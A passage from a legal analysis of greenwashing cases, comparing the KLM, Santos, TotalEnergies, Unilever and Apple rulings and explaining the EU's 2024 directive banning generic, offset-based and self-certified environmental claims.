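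The ruling is also weaker authority on "responsible" than the campaign's name suggests. The court did not rule on the slogan "Fly Responsibly" by itself, and one of the statements it did not object to contained the slogan. It did object to a similar phrase, "travel more consciously", which KLM had used to promote cheap tickets, including tickets to Aruba from €599 in one radio advertisement.

### How the court found an effect on buyers

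The court found that the statements could change buying decisions, without requiring testimony from passengers. It reasoned that KLM had made the statements so that people would take them into account, and could therefore foresee that wrong or incomplete information would affect their choices.

Almost any advertisement would meet this standard, because companies advertise to influence purchases. KLM had argued that its statements would at most attract passengers from other airlines, and would not persuade anyone to fly who was thinking of flying less. That distinction might matter to a climate campaigner, but choosing KLM over a rival is also a buying decision under consumer law, so the argument made it easier to believe that the statements had an effect.

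### What Fossielvrij did not get

The court declared 15 statements misleading and unlawful, and refused nearly everything else.

| Fossielvrij asked for | Why the court refused |
| --- | --- |
| A ban on repeating the statements | KLM had stopped using the 15 unlawful ones, and nothing suggested that it would return to them |
| A ban on similar statements | Nobody could tell clearly enough in advance which statements it would cover |
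| Removal from all media | KLM no longer ran the advertisements, so an order would have been meaningless |
| Letters to ticket buyers, half-page corrections in five newspapers and notices online | Fossielvrij had not shown that the old advertisements still affected purchases, and the press was likely to report the ruling |
| A notice on KLM's website and tickets that aircraft burn fossil fuel and contribute to climate change | The statute provides no basis for such an order |

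Fossielvrij's main request was a ban on similar statements, and the court gave its fullest reasons for refusing it. Whether a claim misleads always depends on its context, and some of the claims might become fair as technology improves, but Fossielvrij wanted a ban with no time limit. The proposed ban was also too vague, like the claims that had lost KLM the case. A company that can't tell what a ban covers may keep quiet about things it is entitled to say, and the court held that this would restrict KLM's freedom of expression disproportionately.

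KLM had to pay €18,211.53 in legal costs, including €15,249.50 for lawyers' fees on the court's fixed scale. It owed no damages, because Fossielvrij had sued under the rule that excludes them, and no fine, because this was a private claim rather than a regulator's prosecution. For a company of KLM's size, the only real sanctions were the court's declaration and the publicity. Vanguard's penalty for its bond fund was several hundred times larger than KLM's costs.

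### The dispute after the ruling

ClientEarth's timeline of the case, which runs to July 2024, lists no appeal, but the two sides disagreed about what the ruling required. Five weeks after the judgment, Fossielvrij NL complained in an open letter to KLM, *Reclames in overeenstemming brengen met wet, vonnis en beloftes* (2024), that the airline's website still used the term "Sustainable Aviation Fuel" and the 75% figure. KLM was also still selling contributions to fuel and tree planting, now as the "CO2 Impact programme". According to the letter, the chief executive of KLM's parent company, Air France-KLM, had publicly denied that KLM misled its customers.

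The complaint about the 75% figure was strong because the court had found that figure unsubstantiated. But the letter also demanded that KLM stop using "sustainable aviation fuel" and "more sustainable aviation fuel" when addressing consumers, which was close to the general ban the court had just refused. Without an injunction, KLM faced no automatic penalty for carrying on, and Fossielvrij would have had to sue again over the new wording.

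Regulators later obtained broader changes. In June 2023, the European consumer organisation BEUC complained about 17 airlines, and the European Commission and national authorities, including the ACM, took up the complaint. In November 2025, 21 airlines, including KLM, agreed to change their advertising (Dutch News, *KLM and 20 other airlines commit to stop misleading green claims*, 2025). According to MLex's *European airlines to modify environmental claims seen as misleading, EU says* (2025), they will no longer claim that a customer's contribution to climate projects or alternative fuel can offset or reduce emissions. They must also stop using vague environmental terms. The KLM judgment alone does not seem to have brought about these changes, since BEUC (2025) found in June 2025, 15 months after the ruling, that greenwashing by airlines was "still rife despite some improvements".

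### Pfanni and "sustainable cultivation"

On 19 November 2026 Hamburg's regional court ruled against Unilever over a potato dumpling dough sold under its Pfanni brand. The packaging said that the product came "aus nachhaltigem Anbau" (from sustainable cultivation). The claimant, the German environmental and consumer group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, gives the court's reasoning in its press release *Greenwashing bei Unilever gestoppt*.

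The court considered "nachhaltig" (sustainable) vague and especially likely to mislead, much like "climate neutral". A company that advertises sustainable cultivation must therefore say which criteria the growers have to meet and how it ensures that they do. Unilever explained neither on its packaging, although there was enough space on the back. It relied on its principles of sustainable agriculture, but gave its growers only non-binding guidelines. The court held that the principles were worthless as support for the claim without a way to secure compliance, and ordered Unilever to stop making the claim.

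The Unilever decision goes further than the KLM ruling. KLM lost largely because it had not told people what it meant. Unilever had a written account of sustainable farming, but the court found that inadequate too, because nothing obliged anyone to follow it. On this reasoning, a company that uses a vague word needs both a published definition and some way to make sure the definition is followed.

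The regional court's ruling does not bind other German courts, although Deutsche Umwelthilfe, which won the case, calls it a landmark. The court applied the law as it stood before September 2026, when stricter European rules on generic green claims took effect. German companies thus faced a demanding standard for "sustainable" even without the new rules.

### When the detail is one click away

Suppose an airline's online banner reads "Fly more sustainably with us" and links to a full and accurate account of the airline's fuel and emissions. The banner alone is as vague as KLM's poster, but the airline has not hidden anything. Is the banner misleading?

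The Hamburg palm oil case shows when a link can help. The packs of two products from the supermarket group Edeka, a margarine and a vegetable fat, carried a "certified sustainable palm oil" seal and two web addresses. The court accepted that a web address can be enough if consumers can find the information with reasonable effort, but found that these consumers could not. The addresses led to general pages about palm oil, and the criteria were several clicks further on, in a PDF that was available only in English and, according to the claimant, 137 pages long. The manufacturer argued that a chain of links was permissible and that interested customers could have the document translated. The court thought it unreasonable to expect someone buying margarine to follow the links or arrange a translation.

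Our imaginary airline does better than that, since its information is one click away and easy to read. But if the page shows that the airline adds 0.5% alternative fuel, it contradicts the impression the banner gave, and everyone who didn't click keeps the wrong impression. The Amsterdam court would probably find the banner misleading, since it did not excuse KLM's phrase "promising solution" even though the caveats were directly below. An Australian court might well agree, since Active Super's investment policy was two clicks away and the judge saw no reason why a member who had read "No Way" would look for exceptions.

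If the page instead shows that the airline's aircraft burn 20% less fuel per passenger than its rivals' aircraft on the same routes, it explains and supports the banner's claim. The airline then has a respectable defence, but it could still fail because the banner doesn't specify which aspect of the flight is better. German law requires only as much information as suits the product and the medium, so a small banner can give less detail than the back of a Pfanni packet. But "20% less fuel per passenger" fits on a banner, and an airline with such a figure will have trouble explaining why it advertised "more sustainably" instead.

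## Pledges about the future: the Santos, TotalEnergies and Vodafone rulings

If an airline pledges to reach net zero by 2040, a claimant can't prove the pledge false when it is made, because nobody can yet measure the airline's emissions in 2040. A ruling in 2040 would come too late for anyone who bought a ticket because of the pledge. Courts therefore ask what the audience would infer from the pledge about the present, such as what the company has planned or has reason to expect.

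### Four things a pledge can convey

A company that says "We will reach net zero by 2040" may be predicting that its emissions will fall that far. It may be saying only that its board wants to reach the target and intends to try. It may be implying that it has a plan, with projects and dates that add up to the target. Or it may be making a promise, which puts it under an obligation to the people who hear it.

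A claimant needs different evidence against each kind of statement. To challenge a stated intention, the claimant has to show that the board never held it, which usually takes internal emails or minutes. A claim to have a plan is easier to check, because the company can show the plan to the court. A prediction is misleading if the company had no proper basis for it. A company may make a promise honestly and break it later. Enforcing the promise then generally requires a contract, because laws against misleading statements don't oblige a company to keep its word.

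In court, companies argue for the reading of a pledge that commits them to the least. Santos argued that it had set a target it intended to pursue, but had never said it expected to reach it. The French oil and gas group TotalEnergies argued that its "ambition" to become carbon neutral was an aspiration, not a commitment. Both companies lost this argument, although Santos went on to win its case.

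### Who has to produce the evidence in Australia

Markovic (2026), in *Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited [2026] FCA 96*, explains that Australian courts presume a pledge lacked reasonable grounds until the company produces evidence, because the company knows what it relied on and a claimant would find it very hard to prove that it had no grounds. Once the company produces its evidence, the presumption falls away and the claimant has to persuade the judge that the grounds were not good enough.

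None of the pension fund Active Super's witnesses could explain the basis for its statements. Santos, by contrast, called four current or former employees, including the executive responsible for making sure its climate targets matched its projects. The claimant, the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), called experts but no witnesses of fact.

Sincere belief does not count as reasonable grounds, and the company can't rely on supporting facts it discovered later. If it qualifies the statement, it needs grounds only for the qualified version. A company that says it will reach net zero by 2040 "if a market for hydrogen develops" doesn't have to show that the market will develop.

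If well-qualified people followed a reasonable process and did their best to be accurate, a judge will need a specific reason to find that their conclusions lacked reasonable grounds. Process therefore matters more here than in the Australian fund manager cases, where it mainly affected the penalty. Still, a reasonable process does not guarantee reasonable grounds, and a statement can be well founded even if the process behind it was poor.

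### What Santos told its investors

On 1 December 2020, Santos announced at its annual investor day that it would cut its emissions by 26–30% by 2030, compared with the 2019–20 financial year, and reach net zero by 2040. It repeated the targets in its annual report and its climate change report in February 2021.

Both targets covered only Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which come from a company's own operations and from generating the energy it buys. They excluded emissions from customers burning Santos's gas, for which the company had a separate 2030 target. ACCR put those customer emissions at about 28.6 million tonnes in 2019–20, compared with 7.74 million tonnes from Santos's operations. On those figures, the net-zero target applied to roughly a fifth of the combined emissions.

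A chart called the Net Zero Roadmap showed how Santos might get to zero. Much of it depended on carbon capture and storage, trapping carbon dioxide and pumping it underground. Santos planned to expand its storage sites, partly to take carbon dioxide from other companies, and to make hydrogen from natural gas while storing the carbon dioxide this produces. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, puts these two components at 2.5 million and 1.5 million tonnes. In an internal note, someone at Santos had called the 1.5 million figure "a nominal number making up the difference", apparently meaning that Santos had calculated the remaining gap to zero and entered that amount in the chart.

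ACCR argued that Santos had presented the roadmap as credible and realistic when it was neither, and that the company lacked reasonable grounds for the targets. It also accused Santos of leaving out important assumptions. According to ACCR, the roadmap did not count the emissions from making hydrogen or from any growth in oil and gas production after 2025, and it relied on figures that were "speculative", "nominal" or "notional".

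### The investor the judge had in mind

Santos had 127,809 shareholders at the end of January 2021. About 80% of them owned fewer than 5,000 shares each, while 284 large holders owned 77% of the company. ACCR wanted the judge to consider how small shareholders without scientific training would read the documents. Santos wanted the judge to consider a narrower audience who followed the energy industry closely and would treat a 20-year target very differently from a short-term forecast.

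The judge chose an audience in between. Santos had put net zero by 2040 on the cover of its annual report, which made it hard to believe that it was addressing only specialists. She assumed investors who were interested in climate change but were not scientists and did not know in detail which technologies would replace fossil fuels. She also assumed they had read at least one of the three documents, but not necessarily all three.

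She also found that these investors would understand that a company can reach a long-term goal in various ways. They would expect Santos to change its plan as circumstances changed, and to tell them about the changes in later reports. This finding was important to the outcome because an investor who expects a plan to change is unlikely to treat a chart of it as a forecast.

### "Clean" gas and "zero-emissions" hydrogen

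The first page of the annual report described natural gas as "a fuel for the future, providing clean energy". ACCR argued that an ordinary reader, perhaps someone with a gas cooker at home, would conclude that burning gas causes only minor emissions. It cited an Australian dictionary that defines a clean fuel as one producing minimal greenhouse gas emissions.

The judge held that "clean" in Santos's report meant cleaner than coal and diesel. Elsewhere in the report, Santos wrote of customers switching from coal and diesel to "cleaner fuels such as natural gas" and listed a target for its customers' emissions. The judge also accepted that ordinary people know that burning gas releases greenhouse gases. The Amsterdam court was less forgiving of KLM's caveats about alternative fuel.

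ACCR had found two internal emails that seemed to help its case. A Santos director had asked whether the company should define "clean", which he took to mean free of carbon dioxide, and a strategy adviser had wondered whether it should say only "cleaner fuels". Both were commenting on drafts that were not in evidence, so the judge couldn't tell how the drafts had used the word. The director had also attended the meeting where the board approved the final climate report, and the judge inferred that he was satisfied with it.

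"Zero-emissions hydrogen" was harder to defend. Santos planned to make blue hydrogen, which comes from natural gas, rather than green hydrogen, which is made by splitting water with renewable electricity. Blue hydrogen production uses carbon capture, which traps most of the carbon dioxide but never all of it. Brett Woods, the executive in charge of the projects, agreed in cross-examination that "zero emissions" involved a "net story", in which offsets would cover the remaining emissions. When counsel pointed out that Santos had left out the word "net", Woods suggested that it was implied.

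The experts disagreed about what people in the industry meant by the term in 2020 and 2021. Mr Snow, Santos's expert, said that people used it loosely. Under cross-examination he could not name any publication that used "zero emissions" to describe blue hydrogen, and in November 2021 he had co-written an article in which he described it as "low emissions, not zero emissions". The judge still preferred his evidence because he had worked in the industry at the time. An article co-written by Associate Professor Beck, the opposing expert, also supported his view, because she and her co-authors had complained in it that many governments treated low-emission and zero-emission hydrogen as much the same thing.

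Markovic concluded that neither "clean hydrogen" nor "zero emissions hydrogen" had a settled meaning in the Australian energy industry. A reasonable investor would have taken both terms to mean hydrogen made from gas, with no net emissions after carbon capture and offsets, mainly because Santos explained the role of carbon capture and had long included offsets in its climate policy.

ACCR replied that if a term has no accepted meaning, a reader without scientific training is more likely to take it literally. That seems fair, and it resembles the Hamburg court's demand that sellers explain "sustainable". The cases differ partly because Santos had given some explanation in its documents. But Santos never put "net" beside "zero-emissions hydrogen", and the judge relied on statements about offsets elsewhere, including in earlier years' reports that many small shareholders would not have read.

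Late in the case, ACCR also alleged that Santos had chosen these words to make people associate its product with green hydrogen. Even if the words had been misleading, the judge would not have considered this allegation, because ACCR had neither included it in its written claim nor put it directly to Santos's witnesses.

### Why a "roadmap" implied uncertainty

Santos's chief executive called its roadmap "realistic, doable" and contrasted it with rivals that had only aspirations. ACCR argued that claims this confident required thorough work. It cited a business professor who said that a company like Santos would normally spend at least four or five months on a well-documented, data-driven analysis, and claimed that Santos had spent only weeks.

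The judge accepted that the language was emphatic. She also rejected Santos's argument that it had described only its intentions, because a company that says it has a "plan to achieve net zero by 2040" is making a claim about its emissions in 2040. Rejecting the argument made little practical difference, since Santos already accepted that it had implied it had reasonable grounds.

But she held that Santos had conveyed a real possibility of success, not a certainty. *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations*, an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), quotes her statement that the 2040 target "predicts what Santos can do if markets, technologies and regulatory regimes emerge as anticipated". A conditional prediction like this needs less support than a firm one. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that the court also gave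 weight to the process Santos had used to set its targets and to the uncertainties it had disclosed.

On that reading, the "nominal number" weakened Santos's defence much less than it would have if the company had made a forecast. A figure calculated by subtraction could not have supported a claim that a specific project would remove 1.5 million tonnes. But if Santos had told investors only that projects of this kind might close the remaining gap, subtraction would give the size of that gap, and the question would be whether such projects were a realistic possibility. The judge found that Santos had reasonable grounds and dismissed every claim.

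The weakness of this reasoning is that an investor looking at the chart could not tell which figures came from engineering studies and which were calculated by subtraction. ACCR said it accepted the court's findings, but that the ruling puts "an enormous burden on investors" to work out what companies mean by ambiguous language and what assumptions they have made. Monash Lens' *Santos greenwashing case* called the decision a more limited development than many had hoped for, but predicted that courts and the public will expect more of such claims over time. ACCR filed an appeal on 17 March 2026.

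### TotalEnergies and the line between consumers and everyone else

In May 2021 the French company Total changed its name to TotalEnergies and ran a large campaign about its role in the energy transition. Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous sued the company in March 2022 under the French version of the EU's consumer law. They objected to claims about carbon neutrality, natural gas and biofuels.

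The Paris Judicial Court (2025) went through 44 communications one by one and found three of them misleading.

| Subject | Communications | Did not contain the disputed claims | Contained them, but outside consumer law | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon neutrality and the energy transition | 30 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Natural gas | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Biofuels | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 24 | 17 | 3 |

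The associations lost more than half of their examples because the words they complained of did not appear in them. They had also attacked messages that would "lead consumers to believe" that the company was on a path compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C, but the court refused to search the documents for an impression that the associations had not specified.

The court excluded another 17 communications because EU consumer law covers only those directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. The directive's preamble exempts material that mainly serves another purpose, such as annual reports for investors. The court held that messages about the group's new name, strategy and climate reports were information about the company, as was a series of posts defending two controversial oil projects in East Africa.

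Many of these messages appeared on Facebook, Instagram or YouTube, where ordinary customers could see them. One Facebook post described gas as abundant, cheap and the fossil fuel that emits the least greenhouse gas. The court still treated it as corporate information because it echoed a report by the board and linked to the group's corporate website. This distinction is generous to companies, since they advertise their brands to sell things. It lets an energy company tell the general public about its climate strategy without being subject to consumer law, as long as it doesn't try to sell anything in the same message.

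The three misleading communications presented the ambition to be carbon neutral as a reason to buy. All were on totalenergies.fr, where French households can sign up for gas and electricity. One announced the new name next to offers such as charging a car with green electricity. Another was on a page headed "The 5 good reasons to choose us", which invited readers to subscribe by phone. The third was under a tab called "Why choose us", and was still online.

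### What TotalEnergies left out

TotalEnergies said it aimed for carbon neutrality by 2050 "together with society". It argued that "ambition" was a weaker word than "commitment", but the court held that the two mean the same to a consumer. The company also argued that carbon neutrality has no single definition, that no law prescribes a company's path to it, and that it had its own plan with published indicators and outside verification.

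The court replied that TotalEnergies had chosen to use the term in its global, scientific sense. The phrase "together with society" echoed the collective goal of the Paris Agreement, and the board's May 2021 report had referred to the agreement when it set out the strategy. The International Energy Agency's 2021 scenario for reaching that goal included no investment in new oil and gas fields beyond projects already approved. TotalEnergies was still developing new fields, and it expected its energy production, including electricity, to grow by 4% a year between 2023 and 2030.

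In the court's view, consumers needed to know that TotalEnergies was following its own scenario, in which it would keep investing in oil and gas, contrary to the scientific recommendations its language evoked. Without that information, they might think that buying its gas or electricity supported a path scientists had recommended. The court did not decide whether the company's strategy could work. KLM's claim to be committed to the Paris goals had failed for a similar lack of explanation.

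TotalEnergies produced a survey showing that French consumers choose their energy supplier mainly on price. The court accepted that price still guides the choice but thought environmental qualities increasingly influence it too, which was enough to satisfy the materiality test.

TotalEnergies had to pay only €39,000, made up of €8,000 in damages to each of the three associations and €15,000 for their combined legal costs. The court also gave it one month to take down the page that was still online and to post a notice of the decision on the home page of totalenergies.fr, where it had to stay for 180 days. If the company missed the deadline for either order, it would owe €10,000 a day for up to 180 days, a maximum of €1.8 million per order. The court refused to make the company publish the ruling in newspapers or attach a climate warning to its future advertising. TotalEnergies did not appeal.

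The associations won an order, unlike Fossielvrij in its case against KLM. The damages were too small to deter a company of this size, so the main pressure to comply came from the daily penalty and the notice on the home page.

### Vodafone and Continental

German campaigners have recently won similar results against companies outside the oil and gas industry. On 4 December 2026 Deutsche Umwelthilfe, the group that sued Unilever over its Pfanni dough, announced that Düsseldorf's regional court had ruled against Vodafone's German company. Vodafone had advertised that it was striving for "net-zero emissions" across its value chain by 2040. It may no longer make this claim without adequately explaining what the target means and how it intends to reach it.

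The ruling restricts how Vodafone presents its target but does not forbid it to have or advertise one. It also applies to a claim that Vodafone was *striving* for net zero, which on its face describes only an intention. If Deutsche Umwelthilfe has summarized the decision accurately, Vodafone had to explain its plan even when it used this weaker wording.

In Germany, a campaign group can send a company a formal warning, and the company can end the dispute by undertaking not to repeat the claim, usually with a contractual penalty for breaking that promise. Continental, the German car-parts supplier, gave up its claims through such an undertaking. Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *Verbrauchertäuschung durch Continental* lists what Continental must stop promising for 2050 unless it provides a plan that people can follow. These promises include "100% climate neutrality", freedom from emissions and "responsible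 value chains". The food company Dr. Oetker gave an undertaking backed by a penalty over its claim of complete climate neutrality from 2050, according to Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *Greenwashing von Dr. Oetker*.

Continental gave its undertaking no later than August 2026, so the older German law applied, a general ban on misleading advertising. Since 27 September 2026, German law has also included the EU requirement that claims about the future be backed by a detailed and independently verified plan. Deutsche Umwelthilfe does not state which version the Düsseldorf court applied to Vodafone, or whether the ruling is final. The date of the announcement doesn't show which version applied, because the Hamburg court was still applying the older law to Unilever in November.

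An undertaking is weak evidence of what the law requires. A company may sign one because it expects to lose, or because changing a web page costs less than a lawsuit.

### Comparing the four outcomes

| Company | Audience | Detail disclosed | Evidence of a plan | Outcome and remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Santos | Investors, from small shareholders to institutions | A roadmap naming the main technologies, with some of the uncertainties | Employees and internal documents, examined at trial | Claim dismissed; ACCR to pay costs, with an appeal filed |
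| TotalEnergies | Households choosing an energy supplier | Renewable projects, but not its plans for more oil and gas | The company pointed to its own scenario, which the court did not assess | Three pages misleading; €24,000 in damages, removal of one page and a notice, backed by daily penalties |
| Vodafone | People who saw its advertising | Too little about what net zero meant or how to reach it | Not reported | Ban on the claim without an adequate explanation |
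| Continental | People who saw its advertising | No plan that readers could follow | Never tested in court | Undertaking to drop the claims unless it gives such a plan |

The European companies' plans were not necessarily worse than Santos's. The Paris court declined to assess TotalEnergies's plan, and the reported German outcomes concern what the companies had told the public. Most of the Santos trial, by contrast, was about whether the company had reasonable grounds, and its internal work counted even where investors had never seen it.

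The audience explains part of the difference. Santos was addressing investors, whom the judge credited with some understanding of how companies pursue long-term goals, while TotalEnergies was addressing household energy customers. If the associations had challenged a similar investor presentation in Paris, they would probably have lost, because the court treated such material as outside consumer law. Australia's rules are broader in this respect, covering statements to both investors and consumers.

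But the courts also gave similar words different meanings. The Paris judges measured carbon neutrality against the Paris Agreement and the science behind it. The Australian judge accepted expert evidence that energy companies used "net zero" to mean a balance between one company's own emissions and its offsets. An oil or gas company can fairly easily claim to be heading for net zero in this sense while it develops new fields. That claim is much harder to make if "net zero" refers to a global goal that, in the International Energy Agency's scenario, rules out those fields.

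### A sincere pledge that the company later drops

Suppose a steelmaker announces in 2026 that it will reach net zero by 2040. Its engineers have costed a hydrogen furnace, the board has approved the first stage, and everyone involved intends to meet the target. By 2029 hydrogen costs three times what the engineers had assumed, and the board cancels the project. Did the company mislead anyone?

Under the Australian rule, it did not do so in 2026, because it had a reasonable basis for its statement at the time. The cancellation doesn't change that, although a judge may treat later events as evidence of the earlier position. If the board had cancelled the project after three months without spending anything, a claimant could argue that it had never been serious or had always known that the figures didn't work. Three years of spending would weaken that argument.

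The company faces more legal risk once it drops its plan. If the board cancels the furnace in March and the website still promises net zero in November, the company has spent eight months making a claim it no longer has grounds for. The Santos ruling would not help it much, because the investors in that case expected the route to change but also expected Santos to report the changes, and silence can mislead people who have reason to expect disclosure. In Europe, too, the steelmaker would be repeating an environmental claim without a plan to support it.

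The date when the company lost its grounds for the pledge may be hard to establish. The steelmaker's engineers might have known in 2028 that the project was in trouble, while the board still hoped that prices would fall. A pledge doesn't become misleading the moment one employee has doubts. But the test is objective, so the board's hope would not protect the company if the facts it had by then no longer supported the pledge.

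Customers who paid extra for the company's steel in 2027 because of the pledge would probably have no claim for a misleading statement, since the pledge was well founded when they relied on it. They also could not make the company keep the pledge unless it was part of their contract. The steelmaker could have treated them more fairly by naming the hydrogen price on which its target depended. They could then have judged the risk themselves, and in 2029 they would have known why the company was giving up the target.

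## European rules that ban green claims in advance

In the European cases described so far, courts judged one statement at a time, and the Amsterdam court refused to ban statements similar to KLM's. Since 27 September 2026, EU countries have also had to ban some types of green claim outright. *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), on empowering consumers for the green transition, adds these claims to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive's blacklist of practices that are always unlawful.

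Claimants challenging a blacklisted claim no longer have to show that it is misleading, because legislators have already decided that it is. The court also doesn't ask whether the claim could have changed a buying decision, but this helps claimants only a little, since the Amsterdam and Paris courts found such an effect without much evidence. The two sides argue instead about whether the statement fits the description on the list, which can still take some judgement. For example, under the European Commission's non-binding *Questions & Answers* (2026) on the directive, a brand name containing the word "green" counts as an environmental claim only if the context is likely to make the average consumer expect an environmental benefit.

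| Type of claim | Treatment | What makes it lawful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic praise, such as "eco-friendly" | Blacklisted | A clear explanation on the same medium, or officially recognised excellent performance |
| A claim about a whole product or business that is true only of part of it | Blacklisted | Limiting the claim to that part |
| A claim that offsets make a product climate neutral or reduce its impact | Blacklisted | Basing the claim on the product's own life-cycle emissions |
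| A sustainability label | Blacklisted | A certification scheme with independent monitoring, or a label established by a public authority |
| A claim about future performance, such as "net zero by 2040" | Judged case by case | A detailed public plan that an independent expert checks regularly |

The general ban on misleading consumers still applies to claims the blacklist doesn't cover, so a company can comply with the blacklist but lose in court on the same grounds as KLM.

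Like the old rules, the new ones cover only communication with consumers, so the distinction that kept 17 of TotalEnergies' communications out of the Paris case would still apply. But if a company copies a sentence from its annual sustainability report into an advertisement, that sentence has to comply.

### Generic claims

The directive defines an environmental claim broadly. It can be a text, a picture or a company name, as long as it is voluntary and part of a commercial communication. It must state or imply that a product, brand or company has a positive or zero impact on the environment, does less damage than others, or has improved over time.

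An environmental claim is generic if the company makes it in words, outside a sustainability label, without specifying it "in clear and prominent terms on the same medium". A picture of a leaf can't be a generic claim by itself, but it can become part of one next to the word "natural". The European Union gives "climate-friendly packaging" as an example of a generic claim. If the company instead says that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources, the claim is specific, but the company must still be able to prove it.

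A company may use a generic claim without explanation if it can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance". It can do so in three ways:

- The product meets the criteria of the EU Ecolabel, the official European label for products with a low environmental impact.
- It meets those of an officially recognised national or regional ecolabel of the same kind, such as Germany's Blue Angel or the Nordic Swan.
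- It reaches the top level for a particular characteristic under another EU law, such as class A on the energy label.

The performance also has to match the claim. A fridge in energy class A can be called "energy efficient", but a detergent with the EU Ecolabel can't be called "biodegradable" unless the label's criteria for detergents cover biodegradability. An ecolabel alone never justifies "sustainable", "responsible" or "conscious", because these words aren't only about the environment. In practice, a company that uses them has to explain them.

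Because a company must explain a claim on the same medium, it generally cannot leave the details one click away. An airline whose banner reads "Fly more sustainably with us" would probably have to put the explanation in the banner, even if the linked page is accurate and easy to read. The Commission says a company should generally not make a claim if there is no room to specify it. This approach is easy to apply, but it also penalizes an airline that burns 20% less fuel than its rivals and gives the figure only on the linked page.

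### Claims based on offsets

The directive forbids companies to claim, on the basis of offsets, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive greenhouse gas impact. "Product" includes services, so the ban covers flights. The legislators thought such claims make consumers believe either that the product itself is climate neutral or that using it has no environmental impact. They also considered emission cuts elsewhere "not equivalent" to a lower life-cycle impact, so a company can't defend the claim by showing that its offsets are high-quality.

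Suppose a chocolate maker emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and pays for equal cuts elsewhere. It cannot call its bars "climate neutral". It can advertise that it paid for those cuts, provided it doesn't suggest they change the chocolate's footprint. If it switches to cleaner ovens and halves its own emissions, it can advertise a reduced footprint, provided it explains the claim on the wrapper and can support it with a proper life-cycle assessment.

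The chocolate maker might instead print "We are a climate-neutral company". According to the European Commission, the offset ban doesn't apply to claims about a whole company. The other rules still apply, so the slogan needs at least a clear explanation on the same medium and must not mislead. But this leaves a gap, because someone who reads the slogan on a wrapper is likely to think it applies to the chocolate.

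### "Climate neutral" in the German courts

German courts had been dealing with "climate neutral" products for several years before the ban took effect. Bardehle's *The “klimaneutral” decision of the German Federal Court of Justice* lists cases about meat, jam and bin bags. The courts disagreed about how much a company had to explain. According to Geschonneck's *Unique selling point oder leere Floskel* (2024), the Schleswig appeal court thought that how a company achieved neutrality was not essential information, while the Stuttgart regional court required an explanation in the advertisement itself. The Düsseldorf appeal court accepted a link to one.

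The Düsseldorf case concerned the sweet maker Katjes, which had advertised in a food trade magazine in 2021 that it now produced everything "in a climate-neutral manner". Making the sweets still caused emissions, which Katjes offset by supporting climate projects. According to DW's *German court rules against 'climate neutral' fruit gum ad* (2024), a Frankfurt-based watchdog against unfair competition brought the case.

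On 27 June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice overruled the Düsseldorf court and held that the advertisement was misleading. "Climate neutral" can mean that a company avoids emissions or that it compensates for them, and readers could not tell which Katjes meant. Reed Smith's *German Federal Supreme Court rules on climate neutral advertising claims* explains that companies must now substantiate the claim "in direct proximity" to it. Katjes could therefore have kept the phrase by explaining the offsets next to it.

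Apple lost a year later because of the quality of its offsets. It had advertised some Apple Watch models as its first "CO2-neutral" product, relying partly on eucalyptus plantations in Paraguay. Deutsche Umwelthilfe sued for an injunction, and on 26 August 2025 Frankfurt's regional court forbade the claim. The main reason, according to MLex's *Apple cannot advertise its watches as CO2 neutral, German court rules* (2025), was that leases on 75% of the project's land run out in 2029, with no guarantee of an extension. If the landowners then cut down the trees, much of the stored carbon could return to the air.

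Apple pointed to "buffer accounts", reserves meant to make up for the loss of the leased land. The court found that they did not offer enough security, according to Sigmalive's *Apple banned from advertising its Apple Watch as CO2-neutral*, which is based on Deutsche Umwelthilfe's account. But Insurance Journal's *Apple Watch Not a ‘CO2-Neutral Product,’ German Court Finds* (2025) quotes an Apple spokesperson who said that the decision had "broadly upheld our rigorous approach to carbon neutrality".

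The EU adopted its ban in February 2024, before both of these rulings, but they illustrate why legislators might prefer a ban. After the Katjes ruling, companies could still sell "climate-neutral" products if they disclosed the offsets, and a claimant who doubted the offsets might have to investigate leases in Paraguay. Under the blacklist, the court only needs to establish that the claim about the product depends on offsets. But the blacklist also stops a company with excellent offsets from using them to call its product climate neutral, however carefully it explains them.

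### Labels and pledges that need an outside check

A company may no longer design a green badge and award it to its own products. The directive defines a sustainability label as any voluntary trust or quality mark that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. Unless a public authority established the label, it needs a certification scheme that is open on fair terms to every trader able to meet the scheme's rules. Those rules must be public and developed in consultation with experts, and the scheme must be able to withdraw the label from traders that break them.

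A company can still own the scheme behind its label, but a competent outside body must check compliance. That body must be independent of both the scheme's owner and the companies that use the label, and the Commission adds that it must be a separate legal entity from the owner. Unilever's non-binding guidelines for its Pfanni growers would not be enough to support a label under these rules.

Pledges about the future are not on the blacklist, so a court still has to consider whether a pledge was likely to affect buying decisions. But the directive now requires the company to support the pledge with clear, objective, public and verifiable commitments, set out in a "detailed and realistic implementation plan". The plan must include measurable targets with dates, and other elements needed to carry it out, such as a budget. An independent expert must regularly verify the plan, and consumers must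 have access to the findings.

A company that makes a pledge like Santos's to European consumers has to publish its plan and have it checked, so unpublished internal work isn't enough. The Commission accepts a link to the plan, such as a QR code that leads to the company's website, but the explanation of a generic claim has to appear on the same medium as the claim.

Regular checks should also make it easier to establish when a company lost its grounds for a pledge. In the steelmaker example, an expert's report from 2028 might record the trouble with the hydrogen project, making it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't know. The value of the checks depends heavily on the expert, who must be independent and competent under the directive. The Commission accepts private auditors and consultancies, which the company can choose for itself. The directive doesn't define "regularly",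 but the Commission suggests a check every year or two as best practice.

### Who enforces the rules, and the Swiss case

Each EU country writes the directive into its own law and enforces it through its own authorities and courts. The rules apply even to packaging that was on the shelves before 27 September 2026. Retailers can cover a forbidden claim with a sticker or add a correction at the point of sale. Authorities may consider whether a company has made reasonable efforts to comply.

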